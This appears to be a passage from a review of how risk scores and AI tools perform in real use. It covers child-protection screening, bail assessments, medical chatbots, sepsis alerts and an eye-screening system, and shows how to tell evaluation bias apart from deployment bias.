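Most of this research comes from a few agencies that gave researchers access, and those agencies may be unusually careful. Studies of national records cover more places but don't track individual workers. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children*, examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties, some of which had adopted scores for use during investigations. Eiermann found that investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often after adoption. The decreases were concentrated among children with fairly low risk and among Hispanic and Black children, while confirmations rose among high-risk children and those from poorer families.

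The working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) reports a substantial fall in confirmations after agencies adopted screening tools, and interprets it as a loss of skill. On this account, workers under time pressure accept the tool's recommendation and spend their time checking it instead of analysing the case. This is plausible, and the behaviour of Allegheny's junior screeners partly fits it. But the fall could equally mean that investigators have become more careful about accusing parents, or that agencies are investigating different families. National records do not show what a worker would have decided without the score, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

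### Worsening, cancelling and repairing a fault

The clearest example of people making matters worse is a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, described by Cheng and Chouldechova. Judges received a risk assessment with a recommended default, which for moderate-risk defendants was release without payment. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants, and racial disparities grew even though the recommendation was the same for both groups.

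In Allegheny, workers' decisions produced a much narrower racial gap than the tool alone would have. Workers also reduced the harm from the wrong scores, because they could still see the correct records. Both protections depended on the workers rather than the model, so a county could lose them by showing screeners only a summary of the original records or by giving them too little time to read the originals.

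The Colorado trial suggests that a risk score can also correct workers' judgement. Workers there seem to have been too ready to investigate low-risk Black families, and a low score may have made them reconsider. If so, a model trained on imperfect records can still improve its users' decisions, provided that its errors differ from theirs.

These results apply only to the way each county used its score. Investigations of high-scoring families rose in Allegheny, which attached a default to high scores, but not in the Colorado county, which had no default. A county that adopts the Colorado model but adds Allegheny's default cannot rely on the trial as evidence that children will be safer.

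## Measuring what clinicians and patients do with a prediction

Child-protection screeners work in teams, with supervisors and written defaults. In health care, the person who acts on a prediction may be a patient alone at home, a doctor reading a scan or a nurse with several other patients. A model's performance when tested alone is a poor guide to how well any of these people will do with its help.

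### Patients who asked a chatbot for advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

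Three groups used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
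|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 45% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 45% is an estimate based on the published odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. The people using a model were also no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

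In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, apparently because they lacked the necessary facts. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only partial information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those.

People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 39% of them correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

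Testing the models alone could not have revealed most of this. When a model receives a whole scenario, the doctors who wrote it have already chosen which facts to mention. A patient at home has to make that choice without medical training.

The participants were not ill, and the experiment ran from August to October 2024 with models that have since been far surpassed. A newer model may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users, so the study is stronger evidence about how to test a chatbot than about how well today's chatbots perform.

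### Simulated patients and the MAI-DxO study

Recruiting people is slow, so developers often use a second LLM to simulate the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success rate on a scenario was unrelated to real people's, so a developer could not have used them to find the scenarios that real people would find difficult.

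Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model act as a panel of physicians, has had some of the strongest results in simulated diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or a physician starts with a short summary and has to ask for anything else, and a separate "gatekeeper" model reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question. The test also tracks the total cost of visits and investigations. In this first study, from 2025, generalist physicians reached the right diagnosis in an average of 20% of cases, while MAI-DxO did so in 80% when it directed OpenAI's o3 model and in 85.5% when set up for maximum accuracy.

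In October 2026, Microsoft published newer results for the system in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the journal, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it diagnosed 80% correctly and the physicians 47%.

This supports the claim that MAI-DxO, choosing its own questions and tests, can reach the right diagnosis much more often than generalist physicians working under the same simulated conditions. The task is harder than an exam question, which supplies all the facts at the start. But the gatekeeper does not simulate patients forgetting symptoms, misunderstanding questions or leaving before a blood test, and nobody has to be persuaded by the answer. The study therefore does not show that patients would get the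 right diagnosis by using the system themselves, that doctors would diagnose better with its help, or that anyone would recover sooner.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Access to the LLM did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the LLM performed strongly by itself. Models have since improved. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. But a hospital still has to test how much its doctors improve when they use the model.

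### Clinicians who saw biased predictions

Predictions can mislead clinicians as well as fail to help them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this happens between April 2022 and January 2023 by showing biased predictions to clinicians in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each viewed nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a systematically biased one, which might, for example, rate anyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

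*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations and fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. Explanations did not significantly reduce that fall.

The two figures allow a rough calculation of when such a tool does more harm than good. If a share *b* of its predictions are biased, the average change in accuracy is

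4.4(1 − *b*) − 11.3*b*,

which is positive as long as *b* is below 28%. Suppose the bias affects only the oldest tenth of patients. Average accuracy then rises by about 2.8 points, and a hospital that looks only at the average will be satisfied. For the oldest patients, accuracy has fallen by 11.3 points.

Explanations of a model's prediction may fail because busy clinicians cannot tell good reasons from bad ones. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says much work remains to develop explanations that clinicians can understand. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a later review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the gain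 from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the first gain may have come from seeing the scan a second time.

The same review found that clinicians in a survey gave high ratings to heat maps that explain a prediction by marking the parts of an image that influenced it. High ratings are poor evidence of safety, because clinicians could also rate an explanation highly if it made them more confident in a wrong prediction.

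### The steps from an alert to a patient's recovery

A clinician in an experiment has a prediction on the screen and a question to answer. On a ward, an alert has to pass through several steps before it helps anyone. The software has to fire, someone has to see the alert, that person has to believe it, someone has to act in time, and the action has to benefit the patient. The share of patients with sepsis whom the alert helps is the product of five probabilities, each among the patients who got through the step before:

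P(fired) × P(seen) × P(trusted) × P(acted on in time) × P(benefits).

If each of them is 80%, the alert helps only 33% of the patients.

Researchers have measured most of these steps for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University that ran in five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the tool screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. The next table covers only the patients who, on later review, had sepsis.

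| Step | Patients | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 9,805 | |
| The tool raised an alert | 8,033 | 82% |
| A clinician assessed the alert | About 7,600 | 94% |
| The clinician agreed that the patient had sepsis | 5,388 | 71% |

The model's sensitivity was 82%, but clinicians confirmed an alert for only 55% of the patients with sepsis. Clinicians also filtered out many false alarms, so 51% of the alerts they confirmed were for patients with sepsis, compared with about 25% of all alerts.

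In patients with sepsis whose alert was confirmed within three hours, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter, after adjustment, than in those whose alert was not. After feedback from staff, one hospital's version of the system raised an alert only once there was a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably made the alerts more believable, but it also delayed them.

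*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports a much lower figure for the second step at another major health system, where staff acknowledged 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. This figure is not directly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, because a nurse can read an alert and act on it without clicking anything. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support that hospitals gave them.

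A hospital can also skip some of the steps between a prediction and the response to it. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that called the rapid response team automatically, without waiting for ward staff to decide. Rapid response calls rose and deaths in hospital fell. If the model is often wrong, however, this arrangement sends an emergency team to patients who do not need one.

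### Why answered alerts look effective

The last step, from timely action to benefit, is the hardest to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes a second TREWS study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was about 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. But the two groups may have differed from the start, as with the child-protection teams that chose when to open a score.

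In the adoption figures, clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert in the evening or at night, or if the patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. Patients with confirmed alerts therefore tended to have more obvious sepsis and to be less ill in other ways, and more of them fell ill while the hospital was fully staffed. They might have done better than patients with dismissed alerts even if the alert had made no difference, and statistical adjustment cannot correct for what staff noticed but did not record. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the bias can instead make the alert look less effective than it is.

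Timing can cause problems even when the patients are alike. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a nonrandomized 2026 trial, followed 2,906 ward patients with a high-risk alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them (48.4%) within 24 hours, and the others served as the comparison group. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the comparison group (about 31).

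Patients who have a cardiac arrest after the alert but before anyone responds end up in the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 patients have an alert and 20 of them will have an arrest whatever staff do, including 8 who will have it before anyone could respond. Staff then reach half of the other 992 patients, including half of the 12 who have a later arrest. The arrest rate is 6 in 496 (1.2%) among patients with a response and 14 in 504 (2.8%) among the rest, so the response appears to have more than halved the risk even though it had no effect.

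The size of the reduction in the 2026 trial is unreliable unless the researchers counted only arrests after a fixed point that every patient in both groups had reached, though the alerts may still have been useful. Randomizing who gets an alert, and then counting every patient whether or not staff responded, avoids this problem.

### What randomized trials of alerts have found

The 2026 review of clinical decision support describes two randomized trials of sepsis alerts. One trial, in 598 emergency patients with sepsis, tested a warning in the electronic record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The message may have mattered as much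 as the prediction, because the pharmacist could get the antibiotics to the patient sooner.

The other trial tested a machine-learning model with an AUC of 0.93 in a large Thai hospital. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital was already treating most patients quickly, so even a model with a high AUC could do little to reduce delays.

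A simple rule can also help patients. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports the SCREEN trial, which included 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used no machine learning and fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs. It first ran silently, and the researchers then made it visible on five more wards every two months, in random order. According to NEJM Journal Watch, an alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were trained to respond and expected to acknowledge it. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days.

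Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for reporting the relative reduction in mortality without discussing how small the absolute reduction was. A 10% relative reduction saves ten lives per 1,000 patients on a ward where 10% would otherwise die, but three where 3% would. The critique also notes that the article's conclusion did not make clear that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Critical Care Reviews accepts that a small effect can be worthwhile across many patients, but says hospitals should weigh it against harms such as unnecessary antibiotics.

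Better care does not always produce a measurable benefit for patients. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomly assigned physicians to receive rapid feedback from an LLM on how well they had followed the American standard for treating sepsis. According to Clinical Trials Arena, compliance with the standard was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it, but intensive-care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, so it was unlikely to detect such a change. Assuming equal groups and 20% mortality without feedback, mortality with feedback would have had to be about 9% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

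*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomized trial published in 2024, tested alerts based on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Among patients whom the model rated as high-risk, those in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. This was a secondary result based on few deaths, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 99%. The comparison is still fair because the model rated patients in both groups, regardless of what their doctors then did.

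Local conditions help to explain why similar alerts have different effects. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* studied four trusts, which run public hospitals in England. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four after they introduced the alerts. After adjustment for patient mix and earlier trends, the fall linked to the alerts was statistically significant in only one. Staff made better use of the alerts on general wards than in intensive care, and when they were already familiar with similar technology.

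### An accurate eye test in Thai clinics

In an older case, local conditions kept a tool from working well even though its predictions were good. Emma Beede and colleagues studied it in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Google had built a system that detected the disease in photographs about as well as specialists, and introduced it in 11 Thai clinics where nurses took the photographs. Patients had often waited weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, but the system could give a result within minutes.

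The system rejected more than a fifth of roughly 1,800 photographs as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, which made it hard to take good pictures. Slow internet connections held up the queue. A patient whose picture the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because the journey could be long and unnecessary.

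Rejecting blurred pictures is a sensible precaution, but it improves the reported accuracy more than it helps patients. Suppose a system rejects 21% of all pictures, regardless of disease, and finds 90% of the disease in the pictures it accepts. An evaluator who tests only accepted pictures will report 90%, but the system will find only 71% of the disease in the clinic. Whether disease is found in the patients whose pictures are rejected depends on whether they can travel to a specialist.

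### Choosing the design of a test

A simulated test is the right place to deliberately show people wrong predictions, because doing so on a ward would endanger patients. It is also the cheapest way to check whether users understand the output. It can't reproduce a night shift, a slow connection or a frightened patient, and it can't measure recovery. Bean and colleagues recommend moving towards more realistic conditions once a tool succeeds with real users in simulated cases. Running the tool silently, as the Saudi hospitals did, is a useful intermediate step because it shows how many alerts staff would receive without requiring anyone to respond.

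A live trial needs a unit of randomization, and using individual patients gives the most information for a given sample size. Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* describes a trial that randomizes each patient's visit to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or both alerts. The researchers can compare the four groups to find out which recipient matters. The drawback is that the same staff treat patients from every group. If a nurse learns from the alerts to look for sepsis earlier, patients in the group without alerts also benefit, and the trial underestimates the effect.

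Assigning whole wards reduces this spillover but needs far more patients, because people on the same ward share staff and habits. In a trial that assigns each ward to one group throughout, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and *ρ* measures how alike outcomes on the same ward are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 patients per ward and *ρ* = 0.01, the factor is about 11, so 20,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,800 whom researchers assign individually. Introducing the alert ward by ward lets every ward have it eventually, but it ties the alert to the calendar. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic was changing both patients and care as the alert spread, and the analysis had to separate the two.

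Leisman, Deng and colleagues alternated seven-day periods with and without a sepsis monitoring system in a single hospital. This design is easier than recruiting 45 wards and accounts for slow trends over time. But patients entered the trial only after a clinician had acknowledged an initial alert, so the result applies to those patients and not to all patients with sepsis.

The choice of outcome can make a successful tool look like a failure. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) combined rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests into one outcome, and found that its risk was 10.4 percentage points lower with the tool. A system that calls the rapid response team automatically, like the one Nahass and colleagues studied, could do badly on that measure while saving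 lives. Calls and transfers are decisions the tool is meant to influence, so a trial should report them separately from deaths and arrests. In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) asks evaluators of sepsis alerts to report the time to tests and antibiotics, the number of alerts staff receive, overtreatment, and any worsening of inequity.

The main comparison should include every patient for whom the tool issued an alert, or would have issued one in silent mode, whether or not staff responded. Results for patients without an alert on the same wards can show whether staff neglected them to deal with alerts. The evaluator should also report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, for day and night, and by age, sex, ethnicity and language, because an average can hide a large loss like the one in Jabbour's study. In two of the English trusts, for instance, deaths fell more among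 older patients than among younger ones. The evaluator has to plan these comparisons from the start, because detecting a difference in effect between two equally large groups takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

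## Working out which bias caused a biased result

Suppose a hospital or an agency finds that its decisions reach a smaller share of the people who need help in one group than in another. The cause may be a weakness in the model that a poor test failed to reveal, or the way staff use the scores. Comparing three figures for each group helps to tell these causes apart. The procedure below illustrates this with invented numbers. It is not an established method, although researchers have developed formal methods for parts of it.

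1. Take the sensitivity that the developer reported for each group, and note the threshold and the definition of the outcome.
2. Run the same model on people from the use population, with the same threshold and definition, and calculate its sensitivity for each group.
3. For the same people, count how many of those with the outcome received the intended action, such as an investigation or a prompt examination, whether or not the tool flagged them.

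| Share of people with the outcome | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the developer's test | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Flagged by the model alone on local cases | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Caught by the decisions staff made | 78% | 45% | 33 points |

The difference between the first two rows shows what the evaluation missed, and the difference between the last two shows what staff use added or corrected. Staff use lowered the score by 2 points in group A and 15 in group B, which widened the gap by 13 points. The evaluation had missed the other 20 points of the final 33-point gap.

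The developer's test did not cause the model's weakness in group B. If the developer had tested on local cases, the report would have given 60% for group B and the hospital would have known about the weakness, but the model would have been just as weak. The weakness has an earlier cause, perhaps too few people from group B in the training data. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, propose the term "model bias" for what an evaluator observes in the finished model, to distinguish it from its possible causes. They add that a bias in the data or the training may or may not affect the finished model.

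### Looking inside the two differences

The second difference becomes more informative with counts. Suppose each group contains 100 people with the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged them | 80 | 60 |
| The model flagged them and staff acted | 76 | 42 |
| The model missed them but staff acted anyway | 2 | 3 |
| Total caught | 78 | 45 |

Staff acted on 95% of the correct flags in group A but only 70% in group B. The hospital should find out why. Perhaps more of group B's alerts arrive at night, or staff have learned to distrust them after many false alarms.

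The 20 and 13 points differ from the amounts that each repair would recover on its own. If staff responded to group B as they do to group A, they would catch 61 people instead of 45, and the gap would shrink by 16 points. If the model flagged 80 people in group B but staff responded as they do now, they would disregard many of the new flags and catch about 57 people, so the gap would shrink by only 12 or 13 points. Closing it completely requires both repairs.

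A narrower gap is not always an improvement. If staff acted on half of all correct flags and caught nobody else, they would reach 40 people in group A and 30 in group B. The gap would be half the model's, but both groups would be worse off than if staff had followed every flag.

Small samples make these estimates less certain. If each group has 100 people with the outcome, the margin of error is about 12 points for the 20-point gap and about 10 points for the 13 points due to use. A hospital with only 20 such people in group B could not tell the two biases apart.

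The first difference can also have more than one cause. Suppose the model catches 90% of the people in group B who have long medical records and 50% of those with short ones. If three-quarters of the group had long records in the developer's test, the model's sensitivity for the group was 80%. If only a quarter of the group have long records at the hospital, its sensitivity there is 60%. The model works as well as before for each kind of patient, but the mix has changed. Sensitivity could also fall to 60% with the same mix as in the developer's test, if the model now catches only 70% of people with long records and 30% of those with short ones. In that case the hospital should look for a change in what the records mean.

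Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, offer a formal method for this step. Let *ℓ* be the model's error, let 0 and 1 stand for the old and new settings, and let *Z*₀(*x*) and *Z*₁(*x*) be the average error in each setting for people with records *x*. The change in average error is then

E₁[*ℓ*] − E₀[*ℓ*] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀].

The bracket is the part of the loss that comes from scoring different people, and the last term is the part that comes from people with the same records having different outcomes. The method applies this split to subgroups, because an average can hide a large loss in one of them. An expert first sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest loss that matter. The software searches one part of the data for a subgroup whose loss seems to exceed that minimum, then tests the finding on the rest. If the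 test confirms the loss, the software checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it.

Similar drops in accuracy can have different causes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because their characteristics were different. The accuracy of a model that predicted health insurance coverage fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between people's characteristics and their coverage differed between the two states. Checking which variables had different averages would have done little to explain the hospital model's drop, because nearly all of them did.

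### When the calculation fails

The calculation needs outcomes for people the tool did not flag. Suppose another 50 people in group B had the outcome, but the model and staff both missed them and nobody recorded it. The model's sensitivity in group B would then be 60 of 150, or 40%, and staff would have caught 45 of 150, or 30%. If the figures for group A are complete, the true gap is 48 points. The evaluation missed 40 of those points, and use of the tool added the other 8. The incomplete records therefore made the evaluation look better than it was and exaggerated the part played by staff. Where such outcomes are missing, an evaluator can report only a range.

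Comparing local sensitivity with the reported figure is also meaningless if the tool serves a different decision from the one its developer tested. If a judge uses a reoffending score to choose the length of a sentence, no local sensitivity figure corresponds to the reported one, because the judge is not trying to identify people who will reoffend. This mismatch between the tested decision and the actual one is itself evidence of deployment bias.

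A distorted record of outcomes is more dangerous, because all three figures rely on it and the calculation still appears to work. Hellström and colleagues warn that if the record consists of people's biased decisions, equal error rates show only that the model is as biased as the world it learned from. A tool that predicts health costs could show no gap in any row and still overlook sick patients the health system spends too little on. Successful treatment can also distort the record by preventing the outcomes that the tool predicted.

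The evaluator's choices affect which difference a fault is counted under. If a hospital raises the threshold to reduce alerts, the re-test should keep the developer's threshold, so that the effect of the hospital's change is counted under use. If the live system feeds the model wrong inputs, as the Allegheny system did when a fault turned some of them into zeros, the evaluator should calculate the score once with the inputs the model received and once with the correct ones. The difference between the two results comes from the software fault, not from the developer's test cases or the staff.

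### The missing fourth figure

None of the three figures shows what staff would have decided without the tool. Better decisions than the model would make alone therefore don't establish that combining the tool with staff helped, because staff may have decided as they did before.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of how a risk assessment affected judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether an arrested person may go free on a signature alone or must deposit money as bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge saw the assessment in randomly selected cases.

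Nobody can observe how people required to pay bail would have behaved if they had been released on a signature, but randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the tool makes it possible to estimate how the number of mistakes changes. In an invented example, each group contains 1,000 people. Without the tool, judges release 750 on a signature, of whom 600 behave well and 150 do not. With it, they release 760, of whom 620 behave well and 140 do not. Mistaken releases fall by 10. Because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Releasing 20 more of them therefore means requiring about 20 fewer to pay bail. The tool has prevented about 30 mistakes per 1,000 people, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown. The method assumes that seeing the assessment affects people's behaviour only through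 the judge's decision, which would be untrue if, for example, judges told people their scores.

In interim data on 1,891 cases from the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time without the assessment and 75% with it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also calculated limits on how well the recommendations would have done alone. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, following them automatically would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made with or without them, largely because the tool recommended bail for too many people who did not need it.

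The Dane County trial indicates that judges would have done about as well without the tool. From the three figures alone, an evaluator would have concluded that the judges made up for much of the tool's weakness when they used it. An organisation without such a trial can at least compare its decisions from before and after the launch, as researchers did in Allegheny.

### The two biases side by side

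| | Evaluation bias | Deployment bias |
|---|---|---|
| When does it arise? | When someone tests the model, or relies on a test that does not fit the intended use | When people apply the output to another task, or act on it in ways the developers did not foresee |
| Who can see it? | Anyone who can run the model on local cases with known outcomes | Staff, managers and the people affected; the developer usually cannot see the decisions |
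| What evidence shows it? | A difference between the reported result and a local re-test with the same threshold and outcome | A difference between intended use and practice, or between what the model flags and what staff do |
| What can a better test set fix? | The misleading figure, including an average that hides a weak group | Ignorance of how well the model predicts for a new task |
| What can it not fix? | The model's weakness, or an outcome that is a poor stand-in for need | Staff's response to the score, or a default that leaves them too little time to disagree |

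### A sepsis alert that comes too late

At Michigan, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model caught far fewer cases once researchers excluded the scores that came after the first signs of treatment. This is evaluation bias, because the tool was meant to give early warning and a test that counts later scores measures something the hospital does not need. One could call it a fault of use, since the hospital was using a model that recognises sepsis to predict it, but prediction was the tool's purpose. Re-testing the model reveals the problem without a study of how nurses respond.

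Whether a biased result counts as evaluation bias or deployment bias depends on the purpose the model was built for. Suppose a developer builds a model to count past sepsis cases for an annual audit and tests it on complete records. If a hospital then connects the model to its ward alarms and the alerts come late, this is deployment bias, because the test result is still correct for audits.

An alert can also come too late even though the model was early. The score may cross the threshold at noon and treatment may begin at two, but the alert may not reach the nurse's screen until three. The model would pass a re-test with the right cut-off, and the failure would appear only in the decisions. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs to know when the score crossed the threshold, when the alert appeared and when treatment began.

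### A model that moves to another hospital

Researchers disagree on how to classify the bias that arises when a model is moved from one hospital to another. Suresh and Guttag classify it as representation bias, while Danks and London call it transfer context bias, a problem with how the model is used. If the new hospital relies on the old hospital's test result, evaluation bias is also present.

When a model moves to a new hospital where the decision is the same and only the patients differ, it is most useful to assume evaluation bias first, because a local test can show whether the old result still holds. If it does not, the model has a weakness that the new hospital could not see from the old result. But if the developer's statement of intended use excludes hospitals of this kind, deployment bias is the better description, because the hospital has gone beyond the stated use, even though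 the same local test would reveal the harm.

Singh and colleagues studied a case that fits neither description. They took a model for predicting unplanned returns to hospital, built at an academic hospital, and applied it to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. Using their method, they identified one variable, the number of emergency department visits, as a likely explanation for both the different mix of patients and the changed relation with the outcome. That combination can mean that the variable is defined differently, and they found that the visits were indeed counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, differences in the patients' records no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any large subgroup.

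If a hospital had accepted "our patients are different" as the explanation, it might have retrained the model unnecessarily. Hospitals should therefore re-test the model on the data that the live system will receive. If analysts first clean that data to match the developer's definitions, they will remove the fault they need to find.

### Do the categories overlap too much?

Suresh and Guttag concede that their categories are "not mutually exclusive". The definitions used here make the overlap larger. If a good test has to represent the conditions of use, then testing a model without the people who will use it is evaluation bias. Whenever staff mishandle a score, one could say that the developer should have tested the model with staff, which would make deployment bias only another name for incomplete evaluation.

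The objection holds in some cases. If a seller tells a hospital that its tool will catch 80% of patients with sepsis, but has never tested whether nurses respond to the alerts, the claim is misleading in the same way as a figure measured on the wrong patients. If the seller says only that the model flags 80% of patients with sepsis, and it does, the evaluation contains no error. Staff may still ignore half the flags, and correcting the reported figure would not help the patients whose flags are ignored.

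The main reply to the objection is that the two biases need different remedies from different people. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, correcting an evaluation means changing the measure *k* or the test cases, while reducing deployment bias means changing *h*, the steps between a prediction and a decision. In the invented example, the developer can publish honest results for group B but cannot make night staff answer the alerts. The hospital can change the staffing but may not have access to a proprietary model.

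This reply is weaker where one organisation has several roles. Allegheny County commissioned its tool, supplied the data, paid for evaluations and wrote the rules that its screeners follow, so responsibility stays with the county whether the fault lies in testing or in use. Locating the fault still determines which part of the county has to correct it. An evaluator can usually avoid the dispute by reporting the two differences separately, because a biased result can have more than one cause.

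### Knowing the stages is not enough

A more practical criticism is that people who know where bias can arise may still be unable to find it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine-learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage of development can cause harm, the students formed small groups and chose an area such as finance or child welfare. Each group had 30 minutes to propose a harm, its causes and possible remedies.

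The child-welfare group said the tool harmed Black communities because it had only three racial categories, White, Black and Other. Black and colleagues point out that this could not plausibly have caused the disparity. The child-welfare group suggested choosing training cases at random as a remedy. Other groups blamed "biased data" or recommended human oversight without saying what it would involve.

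The exercise had no comparison group without the lecture, and the students had neither a working system nor its results to examine. It therefore shows how hard it is to guess a cause from a general description, but not whether the categories help someone who has data. The three-way comparison partly addresses this problem by requiring measurements before anyone proposes a cause. But it only narrows the search to testing or use, and cannot explain why the model is weak or why staff respond differently.

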